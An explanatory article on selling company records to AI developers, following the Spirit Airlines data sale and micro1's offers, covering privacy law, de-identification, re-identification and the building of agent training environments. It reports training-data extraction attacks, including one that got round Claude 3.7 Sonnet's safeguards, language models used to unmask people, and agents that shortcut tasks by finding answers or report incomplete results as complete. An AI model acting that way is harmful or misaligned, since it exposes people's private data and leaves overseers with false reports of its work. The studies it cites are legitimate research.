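| What employees can do | Object in court before the sale | Complain or sue, if they find out |
| What the public can see | The price, the contract and the types of record | Whatever the two sides announce |

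Bradley observes that a healthy firm may hesitate to exploit private data because it fears lawsuits or damage to its reputation, while a firm in financial trouble has less reason to worry. Spirit had no future customers to offend, but the lift-repair company from the earlier example still has customers it could lose.

A company selling to micro1 may also have to promise more than Spirit promised Google. Spirit sold its records "as is". It guaranteed only that it owned them and had authority to sell them, and those guarantees ended when the sale closed. In an ordinary data licence, the seller usually promises that it has the right to supply everything it delivers, and often agrees to cover the buyer's losses if that promise proves false. An owner who accepts $500,000 on those terms could have to repay part of it, or pay out more than it received.

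### Other people's secrets and other people's words

A confidentiality agreement is the most obvious obstacle. Suppose the lift company maintains a hotel chain's lifts and has agreed to keep the chain's information confidential and use it only for repairs. Its files contain floor plans, fault reports and emails about a guest who got stuck. Giving these to micro1 would probably break the agreement, because micro1 is an outsider and would use them to train AI, not to repair lifts. Removing the hotel's name afterwards wouldn't undo the breach.

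The company can ask the hotel chain for permission or leave the chain's files out. Asking tells an important customer that its supplier is selling data, and leaving the files out means searching years of email for every mention of the hotel. An owner might be tempted to do neither and hope that nobody notices. If the chain found out, it would find it hard to prove how much money the breach had cost it, but it could hire another lift company.

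Contracts are the main protection for much commercial information. Legal experts cited by Anews say data-protection laws don't cover material such as company finances, so what happens to it depends on the parties' agreements. A supplier that sent its price list without a confidentiality agreement may have little legal protection.

Some professions have stricter duties. Under American federal law, a tax preparer can commit a crime by disclosing a client's tax information without consent, with some exceptions. The accounting practice from the earlier example therefore couldn't hand over its clients' returns just because micro1 promised to remove the names later. Any company also has to be careful with its lawyers' emails, because clients can normally keep legal advice secret from an opponent in court but may lose that right if they share the advice with an outsider.

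American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If the lift company licensed a file containing its formula for pricing maintenance contracts, it would probably keep this protection under strict confidentiality terms but might lose it under loose ones. De-identifying the file wouldn't help, because a competitor could use the formula just as well without knowing who worked it out.

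An American employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs, which makes copyright less of an obstacle to selling company records. The lift company owns its mechanics' notes and its dispatchers' messages. It doesn't own the hotel manager's replies, and it may not own a manual by a freelance writer unless the writer signed over the rights. A long email exchange with a customer can therefore have two copyright owners, though the buyer pays only the company selling it.

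The hotel manager would probably gain little by suing. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California ruled that training an AI model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires no permission from the authors. Courts give more protection to unpublished writing, such as private emails. But the manager would have to prove that he lost money or that the defendant profited from his particular words, because the fixed damages that make many copyright cases worth bringing are generally available only to people who registered their work in time, and hardly anyone registers an email.

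The rule that employers own their employees' writing also limits what individuals can sell. Mercor has been offering to pay professionals for work they did for former employers, according to AI Productivity's *Mercor Wants to Buy Your Old Work to Train AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A banker who built a financial model at her old job can explain her method to an AI developer, within the limits of her confidentiality agreement, but the model itself most likely belongs to the bank.

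### Employees' privacy in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act is the American privacy law that matters most here, partly because Spirit and Google used its definition of de-identified data in their contract. PPC Land reads the contract's protection for "consumers" as excluding employees, but the Act defines a consumer as any California resident and has applied fully to employees since 2023. The Act may have helped Spirit's staff in California, though the airline had its headquarters in Florida and many employees lived elsewhere.

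Employees in California can ask what personal information their employer holds about them, have some of it deleted and tell the employer not to sell it. Any exchange of personal information for money or something else of value can count as a sale, and that includes many licences.

But many of the companies micro1 is trying to buy from may be too small for the law to apply. It covers businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, those that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households, and those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. It would not normally cover a lift company with 60 employees and $15 million in revenue.

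Covered companies can avoid most of the duties by selling only de-identified data, which no one can reasonably link to a particular person or use to infer things about that person. The company holding the data must take reasonable measures to keep it de-identified, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and bind any recipient to the same rules. Google made such a commitment in the Spirit contract.

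Tonic AI was to clean Spirit's records before Google received them, but if a Californian company sends raw files to micro1, those files still contain personal information. The company could perhaps solve this by hiring micro1 as a service provider, which may process the raw files only on the company's behalf and under a contract that limits what it does with them. micro1 would remove the identities as a service provider and then receive the cleaned version as a licensee. The company would have to place a lot of trust in one firm to fill both roles, which Spirit had preferred to keep apart.

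### European law

European law is stricter about telling people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and can't freely reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. An employee's consent usually counts for little, because few people feel free to refuse their boss. The regulation matters to an American company with an office in Berlin. Britain, one of the countries where micro1 is looking for sellers, kept a similar law after leaving the European Union.

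Anonymous data is outside the GDPR. Pseudonymised data is harder to classify because codes replace the names, but someone still holds a key that shows who is who. The EU Court of Justice ruled on such data in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of these to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, objected that the agency hadn't told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte might receive their comments.

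The court held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The comments were personal data for the agency, which could identify who wrote them, but might not be for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way to do so. The agency should have told people about Deloitte either way, because its duty to inform them applied when it collected the comments.

The ruling helps micro1 more than it helps the seller. Suppose a German company takes messages its employees wrote in 2019, replaces their names with codes, keeps the key and sends the messages to micro1. If micro1 can't identify anyone, it may be free of many GDPR duties. But the German company still holds personal data and has to tell employees about the new use and who will receive their messages. It couldn't have mentioned micro1 in 2019, so it would have to tell them before the transfer. If micro1 gets the raw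 files and adds the codes itself, it loses its advantage under the ruling.

It has also become harder to call the data anonymous. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted new guidelines. Under these, data counts as anonymous only if nobody concerned could single out one person's record, link it to other records about that person, or infer something specific about them. A journalist at IO+ thinks Spirit's package would still fall under privacy law in Europe. That is a reasonable view, since Spirit's contract required the cleaning firm to keep related records linked.

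Bankruptcy doesn't remove these duties, although regulators haven't always been clear about what it permits. According to IO+, the Dutch privacy authority said in 2001 that bankruptcy trustees may not sell personal data, but withdrew that position in 2017.

### Whether workers should have a say and a share

An employer can make a fairly strong case for selling its records. It owns the email accounts and paid employees for the time they spent writing the emails. Many staff handbooks warn that the company can read messages on its systems. Removing the names properly means no employee has to fear embarrassment. A bankrupt company must also consider its creditors. Spirit said it was glad to have reached an agreement with the unions while getting as much as it could for its creditors, according to Boursorama's *Google s'engage à mettre en place des mesures supplémentaires de protection*.

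The workers answer that owning a record doesn't entitle a company to use it however it likes. A clinic, for example, owns its patient files but can't publish them. The members of Congress who wrote to Google noted that workers had to provide some of this information as a condition of their employment. A flight attendant who joined Spirit in 2012 may well have accepted that her manager could read her emails, but she can't have agreed to let Google train AI on them, because nobody was proposing that at the time.

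De-identification can protect a worker's privacy, but it doesn't address the objections about choice and pay. Even if de-identification were perfect, an AI agent could still learn from how she calmed a stranded family. She would have helped train a system that could do part of her job and received nothing for it.

Spirit's workers had reason to be angry about money. About 17,000 people lost their jobs when the airline shut down. Flight attendants were still owed holiday and sick pay in August, their union's president, Sara Nelson, told Hong. Google's $10 million goes first to the lenders who financed the bankruptcy, according to Novaknown. Spirit asked for up to $10.7 million in bonuses for the 130 to 140 employees who stayed to close the company, and wanted to base part of its three top executives' pay on how much the asset sales raised.

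Sharing out the $10 million wouldn't have changed much for anyone, though. It comes to about $590 for each of the 17,000 people who lost their jobs, or $57 each if split among everyone in the personnel records. Employers can also argue that the wages they paid covered the work and any later use of it. That is a good legal argument, but it is less convincing as a matter of fairness, because people agreed to those wages before they knew that their old messages could be sold to train AI.

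The case for telling workers about a sale is stronger than the case that they are owed a share of the proceeds. Advance notice is a small burden on the company, and it lets workers point out conversations about, say, a divorce or an illness that a data-cleaning program might miss. It also gives them a chance to object, which can work even without going to court. ITPro reports that Meta had to pause a plan to track its employees for AI training after an internal backlash.

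Nelson told Wired that her union will ask other airlines for data-protection clauses in their labour contracts and has begun talking to state politicians about new laws, Infobae reports. Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, called the Spirit settlement a fairly good result for employees and expects unions to bargain over privacy in future sales. He suggested a simpler solution, banning the sale of data altogether.

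Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and the small and mid-sized companies that micro1 is looking for are especially unlikely to have one. If the lift company's 60 employees have no union, in most states no law requires its owner to tell them about the licence, let them remove private conversations or share the payment with them.

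## Removing personal and confidential information

If the law doesn't require the lift company's owner to warn the staff, their main protection is the removal of personal and confidential information from the files. In an ordinary partnership, micro1 does this itself after receiving the raw records, and it hasn't published its method in detail. The usual stages are well known, though, and a short email thread shows what can go wrong at each.

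In this invented thread, a hotel lift gets stuck with a guest inside. A dispatcher writes to a mechanic, the mechanic reports to the operations manager, and the manager decides what to do about the bill.

| Email | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher to mechanic | 14 March 2023, 9:12. "Marcus, car 2 at the Bellmont is stuck again, ticket 48213. Tom Okafor (555-0142) says a guest was in there for 50 minutes and Channel 6 has called. Can you go? I know you're only just back from surgery." | 2 May 2023, 9:12. "Alan, car 2 at the Ashby is stuck again, ticket 90377. Peter Lang says a guest was in there for 50 minutes and the local news has called. Can you go?" |
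| Mechanic to manager | 14 March 2023, 11:40. "Door sensor, third time in two months. They fail when the lobby's damp. We should replace all four. Send Luis, I can't do the shaft with my back like this." | 2 May 2023, 11:40. "Door sensor, third time in two months. They fail when the lobby's damp. We should replace all four. Send Sam, I can't do the shaft with my back like this." |
| Manager to dispatcher | 14 March 2023, 15:05. "Replace all four and take $900 off invoice 7731. They pay us $6,400 a month, twice what the Carlton pays, and the contract's up in June." | 2 May 2023, 15:05. "Replace all four and take $900 off invoice 51206." |

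### From finding names to rewriting the story

Phone numbers and email addresses follow fixed patterns, so a simple search finds most of them. Names are harder to find. A program can search for everyone in the staff directory, but it may also flag ordinary words such as "mark" and "grace", and it will miss people who aren't listed, such as the hotel's manager. Cleaning software therefore usually includes a language model that identifies people, places and companies from context. The model may still misread office slang, for example by mistaking a motor that the mechanics call "the old lady on Fifth" for a customer.

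That mistake does little harm, but missing a real person does more, and even a very good program will miss many people in a big archive. If each of Spirit's roughly 100 million emails had contained one identifying detail, a program that found 99.9% of them would have missed 100,000. In the thread above, the software caught the word "surgery" but missed "my back like this", which looks nothing like a medical record.

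The program then replaces each detail with a stand-in, which has to be the same everywhere. Marcus Webb may be "Marcus" in an email, "mwebb" in the ticket system and "M. Webb" on a time sheet. All three have to become Alan, or an agent will treat them as three people. One advantage of invented names over blanks and codes is that a real name the program misses is hard to tell from the fake ones. The program moved the dates forward by exactly seven weeks, which preserves the gaps between events and the days of the week.

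To use the same stand-in for a name every time, the software needs a table or secret formula that links the two. Anyone who obtains it can recover the real names. A careful data cleaner destroys it when the job is finished, but has a reason to keep it if the company sends new records every month.

Confidential information has no fixed form, and a record with no names in it can still reveal a price. The $6,400 fee is secret at this company but could be on another's public price list, so someone who knows the business has to set the rules, for instance by holding back the contracts folder or one client's files. Fortune (2026) reported that the flight attendants' union raised this problem in the Spirit case, complaining that the auction filing "does not address whether the contents of the record are confidential".

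The cleaner removed the hotel's price from the last email by deleting the whole sentence that contained it. That sentence also explained why the manager gave the discount, so in the cleaned version she gives away $900 for no apparent reason.

A synthetic rewrite can sometimes fix this. On its page for sellers, micro1 says some datasets may go through rewrites that "preserve workflow structure while reducing direct ties to original records". A language model could restore the manager's motive without revealing the hotel's fee by turning the stuck lift into a jammed loading door at a warehouse. In the new version, the repairer finds that the same part has failed three times and suggests replacing the whole set, and the manager reduces the bill because the customer's contract is about to run out.

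The ticket and the invoice need the same rewrite, however, or an email about a warehouse door will be followed by an invoice for lift sensors. Even with consistent changes, a rewrite that keeps the workflow also keeps the order of events, so people can still recognise a story if it is unusual enough.

### The links that make records useful also give people away

An agent learning to deal with the hotel's complaint has to follow the hotel from the email to the ticket to the invoice. Records have referential integrity when every reference from one record to another leads to a record that exists. Spirit's August contract used this term when it required the cleaning firm to keep related records linked. PPC Land points out that such links make linkage attacks possible. In these attacks, someone matches cleaned records against facts they already have from other sources.

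Mondaq's *Data For Sale* describes the conflict between commercial value and privacy as the central legal challenge of such sales. The union was also concerned about privacy. According to Fortune, it feared that intact links would let someone follow confidential records through the archive. Smalley doesn't mention the clause in her account of the terms the judge approved in November, so it's unclear whether the unions got it changed.

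Privacy researchers can measure part of this risk with k-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney set out in a 2002 paper. It starts from the details that an outsider might plausibly know about someone, such as a job title or a date. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same combination of those details as at least k − 1 other records. With k = 5, an outsider who knows all of those details about someone can't narrow the search to fewer than five records.

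Suppose the lift company replaces its employees' names but leaves everything else in this table alone.

| Stand-in | Job | Week | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | Mechanic | 13 March | Worked overtime |
| Sam | Mechanic | 13 March | Worked overtime |
| Joe | Mechanic | 13 March | Worked overtime |
| Ruth | Dispatcher | 13 March | Swapped a shift |
| Nina | Dispatcher | 13 March | Swapped a shift |
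| Carl | Safety trainer | 13 March | Broke a leg in a lift shaft |

The mechanics form a group of three and the dispatchers a group of two. Carl is alone, so k for the whole table is 1, the lowest possible value. If the local paper named the trainer who broke his leg that week, anyone who read the story can identify Carl. Because the cleaner used the same stand-in for him everywhere, that reader can also find his emails, his time sheets and his complaint about his boss. Shifting the dates would slow this down a little, but Carl could still be identified because he is the company's only safety trainer.

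The company could hide him in a group of four by calling him and the mechanics "field staff" and replacing each event with "worked unusual hours", but an agent would then learn nothing about accidents from the table.

That trade-off is tolerable in a table with four columns, but less so in email, where almost any remark might be something an outsider knows. A few ordinary facts about one person soon form a combination that nobody else has. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined 15 months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

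Airline records are full of places and times. Spirit's schedule listed about 5 million crew pairings, the sequences of flights that a crew works together. If the cleaned data links these pairings to pseudonyms for individual flight attendants, someone could identify an attendant from a few dated stopover photos, then read any other records under her pseudonym.

Legal standards don't remove the conflict. PPC Land reports that the August contract applied the federal health-privacy rule to health information, in addition to California's standard. One way to comply is to remove 18 kinds of detail, including every date about a person more exact than the year. Without those dates, nobody can tell whether the manager gave the discount before or after the hotel complained. The other way is to have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. This can allow dates and links to stay,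 but it depends on the expert's judgement of what an attacker could do.

### What people and AI models have worked out from cleaned text

Google has argued that this kind of cleaning can fail. European competition rules require it to share search data with its rivals, and the European Commission planned to protect users by removing account numbers, internet addresses and precise times. Sergei Vassilvitskii, a scientist at Google, told the Commission that his team had re-identified individual users from such data in under two hours, according to *Even Google Says “Anonymized” Data Isn’t Anonymous*. Google was resisting the Commission's plan and had an interest in finding a weakness. Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, contrasted this with Google's position in the bankruptcy court, where it was content to call Spirit's records anonymous.

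Still, replacing names consistently has exposed people before. In 2006 AOL, the internet company, released the searches of more than 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Within days, New York Times reporters had worked out that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for several people with her surname. Neither search identifies anyone by itself, but the reporters could combine them because AOL had given all her searches the same number. Consistent replacement links an employee's emails in the same way.

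Language models have made this sort of detective work easy. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the raw comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer facts such as their age, income and location. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Even after the comments went through a commercial tool that removes personal details, GPT-4 got the location right more than half the time. It inferred facts about the users but did not name them.

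Two studies from 2026 identified people by name from text without direct identifiers. Anthropic had published interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li used ordinary language models with web search to look for the research that scientists described in 24 of these interviews. The models matched six interviews to specific publications, and so to their authors. This is probably the closest published parallel to office records, since the scientists were describing their jobs.

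Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested matching on a larger scale in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. In one test, they took people who had openly linked their account on the technology forum Hacker News to a LinkedIn profile, removed the direct clues from the forum posts, and had language models search for the right profile. In the best result across their tests, the system found 68% of the people it was looking for, and 90% of its proposed matches were correct. The best older method found almost nobody. Today's models are considerably stronger than those in any of these studies.

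However, a dispatcher at a lift company may have no public writing to match against, unlike scientists and forum users, who leave a lot. An AI lab also has little reason to try to identify her. The people with a reason are those who already know her, such as a former colleague or her spouse's divorce lawyer, and they would first have to get the files. Google has promised not to re-identify Spirit's employees, but that promise doesn't bind a thief who copies the archive. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever such a dataset is "copied, licensed or breached", somebody finds a way to connect the data points.

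People who remove personal information from data can use language models too. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab and colleagues had one model infer personal facts from a text and another rewrite the phrases that revealed them, repeating this over several rounds. The resulting text revealed less personal information than text anonymized by a commercial tool, and kept more of the original meaning. In the lift company's thread, such a system might well detect the mention of Marcus's back.

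### When a model repeats what it has read

The model itself can also reveal personal details. Bobby Samuels, who runs the data broker Protege, warned that badly anonymised records "could leak into model output", Futurism reports. This is the opinion of someone who sells vetted data, but experiments on raw text support it.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI blocked that trick, but newer models also memorise training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*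 (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got round Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and had it reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word.

A famous novel such as *Harry Potter* appears on the web many times, and repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) found that models trained without the duplicates repeated memorised text about ten times less often. A single email from a lift company should therefore be much less likely to be memorised than the novel. But email programs quote the earlier messages in every reply, so the first message in a thread of 12 can appear 12 times, and again in each recipient's mailbox. Removing those copies protects people even if their names stay in the text.

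These experiments concern raw text. A model trained on the cleaned thread could still repeat it word for word, but the text would refer to Peter Lang at the Ashby, and both are fictitious. The remaining risk is that the model could repeat real details the cleaner missed.

Rewritten text is safer still, though not perfectly so. In *The Canary's Echo* (2025), Meeus and colleagues trained language models on private records and used them to generate synthetic ones. They could then tell better than chance, from the synthetic records alone, whether a particular original had been in the training data. That is a much smaller leak than a name and a phone number. micro1's rewrites may be riskier than the study's synthetic records if each one follows a single original closely. There doesn't appear to be a published test of either danger on a model trained with a licensed company archive.

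### What micro1 promises

micro1 describes its cleaning differently on different pages.

| | Page for sellers | Recruiting page |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details | micro1 removes them "when relevant" | micro1 exposes no customer information |
| Confidential matter | The two sides agree on what to redact | micro1 removes all of it |
| Original records | micro1 keeps them for an agreed period | micro1 deletes them after processing |
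| Deletion | On request or at the end of the engagement, under the agreed terms | After processing, with no request needed |
| Checking samples | The seller can look at "representative samples" before use | No mention |
| Synthetic rewriting | Possible for some datasets | No mention |

micro1 doesn't say who decides what is relevant. "When relevant" may only exclude documents that have no personal details to remove, such as blank inspection forms. But a few answers further down, the same page has a looser version, under which micro1 "may" remove personal information depending on the nature of the data.

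By contrast, micro1 overstates the removal on its recruiting page, where it says that "all confidential information is removed". That can't be literally true, because micro1 pays its highest rates for proprietary data. Nearly everything in the lift company's archive is confidential in the ordinary sense, including the fact that its door sensors fail in damp weather. micro1 presumably means the most sensitive items, such as passwords and contract prices. On another recruiting page, it invites companies to contribute "anonymised operational knowledge", which could suggest that companies anonymise the data before sending it, but elsewhere it offers to do this for them.

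A seller can rely only on the contract. The recruiting page promises to delete "original datasets", but that promise doesn't cover the cleaned copies, the rewrites or the table that connects real names with stand-ins. An "agreed period" could be a month or five years. micro1 says only a limited number of staff can see the data and that it processes each company's records separately. Both are sensible precautions against a leak inside micro1, but neither protects the copy a lab receives.

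Ansari is franker than his company's recruiting page. He admits that the anonymisation isn't foolproof, according to Small.

### What a 1% sample can catch

micro1 doesn't say how large the "representative samples" are. The 1% sample that it offered in its bid for Spirit's records can serve as a test case.

Suppose that m documents in an archive still identify somebody, and that each document has a 1% chance of being in the reviewer's sample. The reviewer has a 99% chance of missing any one of these documents and a 0.99^m chance of missing them all, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99^m.

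| Leaking documents | Chance that a 1% sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A sample with no leaks is therefore good evidence that an archive has fewer than about 300 leaking documents, but poor evidence that it has fewer than 50. These thresholds are the same whatever the size of the archive. For Spirit, 300 leaking emails among 100 million would be a remarkably clean result, but for a lift company with 60 employees, 300 would be five per employee.

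The table's figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises every leak. A reviewer who notices only half of them has a 39% chance of catching at least one when there are 100. An outsider would probably overlook "my back like this", but the company's office manager would know at once who had written it. This is an advantage of letting the seller check the samples, as micro1 does in its ordinary programme.

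Reading even a small sample is also slow. One per cent of 100 million emails is a million, which at 30 seconds each would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's working time. Software would therefore have to do most of the checking, and if it resembles the software that did the cleaning, it will tend to miss the same things.

Some leaks are easier to catch than the table suggests because the same detail appears many times. If the cleaner missed Marcus's nickname and it appears in 400 emails, a 1% sample has a 98% chance of including at least one of them, and a search can then find the rest. A remark that appears only once is more likely to get through.

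Random samples are least useful for showing what someone could learn by combining records. The accident report about Carl and the email in which he complains about his boss may each look harmless. A 1% sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both, and a reviewer who reads each document separately might still pass both. To test for this risk, a reviewer needs every record about a small group of people. Before micro1 sends anything to a lab, a seller could choose 20 employees, give their complete cleaned files to an AI agent with web access, and count how many it can name.

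## How company records become training environments for agents

An agent can't practise in an archive, even a thoroughly cleaned one. In a panel discussion published as Norwest's *The Rise of Reinforcement Learning Gyms and the Future of Agentic AI* (2026), Ansari said there is "almost no case" in which a developer can train on a company's data straight from a database. At the very least, he said, somebody has to sort and clean the data. Building an environment takes much more work. micro1 has described only parts of its method, but several other builders have explained theirs in detail.

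### The parts of an environment

An environment begins with a starting state, which is everything in the simulated company when the agent starts work. In the earlier invoice case, where a supplier charges $4,800 for a $4,200 order, the starting state includes an inbox containing the new invoice, a purchasing system where the order is still open, and several years of other files.

The agent acts on the simulated company through tools, which are commands for searching the email, opening an order, sending a message or approving a payment. The tools have to change the company's records as well as read them. For example, if the agent approves a payment, the balance in the mock accounts must fall.

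The task is a written instruction, such as "Please deal with this invoice." Language models usually play the people the agent may need to talk to, here the warehouse manager, the finance director and the supplier. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a set of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, gave agents such colleagues, but simulated colleagues are still fairly rare. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says most people tell him that 60% or 70% of their work tasks involve other people. He guesses that only about 1% of tests for agents measure this. The last part of the environment is the grader.

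Surge AI's paper *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest descriptions of a training environment. The environment is an invented online shop for computer parts, where the agent works in customer support. The shop has more than 2,500 records of 14 types, from orders to warranty policies, and the agent has 23 tools. One search tool returns at most 10 results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When GPT-5.2 was asked for every November order of a product, it got exactly 10 results and reported them as the complete list, even though they went back only to 18 November.

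That shop is fictional, and so is Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer that Turing made up, with salaries, workplace disputes and office gossip. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation* took the example from a report in The Atlantic. The builder of an invented company has to add the difficulties by hand. Turing's *Agentic Environments* gives an example in which the date 07/10/2026 could mean July or October, and the agent can tell which only by noticing another date, 13/12/2025, that must start with the day. A real archive already contains many such difficulties, so the builder's job is to find an episode that will make a good task.

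### Turning an old dispute into a task

A suitable episode contains a decision, and its files show most of what people knew when they made it. An expert must also be able to tell a good result from a bad one. The full invoice case below is entirely invented.

| Date | What happened | What the archive holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | The company ordered 14 pallets of boxes at $300 each | An order for $4,200 |
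| 9 June | The warehouse manager agreed by phone to take two more | Nothing |
| 10 June | A truck delivered 15 pallets | A signed delivery note for 15 |
| 12 June, 9:05 | The supplier billed for 16 pallets | An invoice for $4,800 |
| 12 June, 10:30 | A clerk asked the manager about the extra $600, and he remembered the two pallets | A chat |
| 13 June | The finance director said to pay this once and get paperwork in future | An email |
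| 14 June | The company paid $4,800 | A payment record |
| 2 July | The director added a rule about changes to orders | The current purchasing manual |
| 20 July | A stock count came up one pallet short | A spreadsheet |

Nobody opened the delivery note, so the company paid for a pallet that never came. The right amount was $4,500.

The builder picks a cut-off just after the invoice arrives, at 9:05 on 12 June, and restores the company's records to how they stood then. According to Inc. Russia, one of micro1's three ways of using company data is to freeze it in this way at a certain date and supply it as a simulation.

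Email is the easy part because every message has a date, so the builder can remove the later ones. Databases are harder because many show only the current state of each record. The purchasing system now lists the order as paid and closed, and the builder needs a backup or a log of changes to restore it to its earlier state. Other clues to the outcome are easy to overlook, such as a possible "paid" stamp on the filed copy of the invoice, or the rule in the current manual that exists only because of this dispute.

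If the builder misses one of these, the agent may find the answer instead of working it out. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI and heard that models in programming environments had solved a task by looking up later versions of the same code, in which a programmer had already fixed the fault.

The later records are still useful to the builder. Without the stock count, an expert might have assumed the clerk got it right.

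The builder then words the task. "Check that all 16 pallets arrived" would reveal the problem, while "Please deal with this invoice" leaves the agent to find it. The builder also decides how many unrelated files to keep. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared agents in a company that existed before anyone wrote the tasks with agents in smaller worlds that experts had built around each task. The agents scored higher in the tailor-made worlds on seven of eight tasks because they found the relevant evidence more often. Agents that found it passed 84% of the criteria in the full company and 83% in the tailor-made worlds. A builder who keeps only the order, the invoice and the delivery note therefore removes much of the task's difficulty.

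### Writing the rubric and testing it

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on an AI model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a common design for graders, a rubric made of small yes-or-no items. Ordinary code checks the items that have a definite answer, such as a value in a database, and a language model judges the rest. A first draft of the rubric for the invoice might look like this:

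| Criterion | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| The agent asked the warehouse manager about the extra pallets before approving any payment | Code, from the log of the agent's actions |
| The finance director approved going over the order | Code, from the purchasing system |
| The accounts show $4,500 approved for payment | Code, from the accounts |
| The agent asked the supplier for a corrected invoice | A language model, from the email |
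| The agent left a note explaining the difference between order, delivery and invoice | A language model, from the note |

A second expert can then try the task without seeing the answer, to check whether it is possible. The builder also runs some agents on it. Foody says the team at Mercor scores ten attempts and checks whether the scores match people's judgments of the work. The *MiMo-V2.6* team uses models of different abilities for this, because weak and strong models make different mistakes.

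Suppose one agent puts the whole invoice on hold and asks the supplier for a corrected one. Many finance departments would prefer that, but the draft rubric marks it down because the accounts don't show $4,500. A benchmark described in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) has a similar weakness. It compares the final records with a reference copy, so an agent fails if it makes the right decision but enters it in an unusual way.

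The builder might change the criterion to "the agent approved no more than $4,500", but an agent that did nothing would satisfy it. A better criterion accepts either a $4,500 payment or a hold with a reason attached. Each of the five criteria needs this care, which helps explain why a single item of expert data often takes 15 to 25 hours to make, by Ansari's estimate.

AI can help with the drafting, but it can't yet do the whole job for the strongest models. Foody says Anthropic's model Fable can't reliably write criteria for its own mistakes. It might get half of them right, which he considers too noisy to train it on. He sells the services of human experts, so he has an interest in saying this, but a model probably can't always spot errors that it couldn't avoid.

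### How a score changes the model

In training, the model tries the same task several times. Mehta and colleagues used 16 attempts, each in its own copy of the simulated company, so a payment in one attempt didn't show up in another. Four are enough to show the arithmetic. If r_i is the score of attempt i, meaning the share of the five criteria that it met, then one common method computes an "advantage" for it:

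A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is the group's average score, and the standard deviation measures how far the scores spread around it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, introduced the method in 2024 and called it group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO.

| Attempt | r_i | r_i − mean | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Meets all five criteria | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.26 |
| 2. The same, but leaves no note | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.63 |
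| 3. Takes the manager's word, gets approval and pays $4,800 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| 4. Asks the manager, then stops | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.26 |

The mean is 0.6. The four squared differences from it are 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16. Their average is 0.10, and the square root of that is about 0.316. Dividing each difference by 0.316 gives the last column.

The training program then adjusts the model slightly, making the actions in attempts 1 and 2 more likely and those in attempts 3 and 4 less likely. The further an attempt's advantage is from zero, the stronger the adjustment. Attempt 3 is what the real employees did, so this training moves the model away from copying them.

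The adjustment is crude because every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. Attempt 2 therefore also makes the agent slightly more likely to leave no note, and attempt 4 makes it slightly less likely to ask the warehouse manager, even though asking was sensible. Over thousands of tasks, these errors mostly cancel out because good steps appear more often in good attempts.

If all four attempts fail every criterion, or all four succeed completely, each score equals the mean (0 or 1) and the differences are all 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are then zero and the model doesn't change. Under this method, the agent therefore learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, however realistic the records behind it are.

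This is why builders care about difficulty. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the agent to succeed at a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If an agent succeeds 2% of the time and the grader gives only a pass or a fail, 16 attempts have about a 28% chance of including a success (1 − 0.98^16). With 64 attempts, the chance rises to about 73%. One interviewee also suggested dropping a task as too easy once the agent passes it about 70% of the time.

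Partial scores help with hard tasks because even when no attempt gets everything right, they separate an attempt that meets three criteria from one that meets two. That is a good reason to score the invoice task on five criteria during training, even if an employer would care only whether the whole job was right. Mehta and colleagues trained on the share of criteria met but counted a task as passed only if the agent met all of them.

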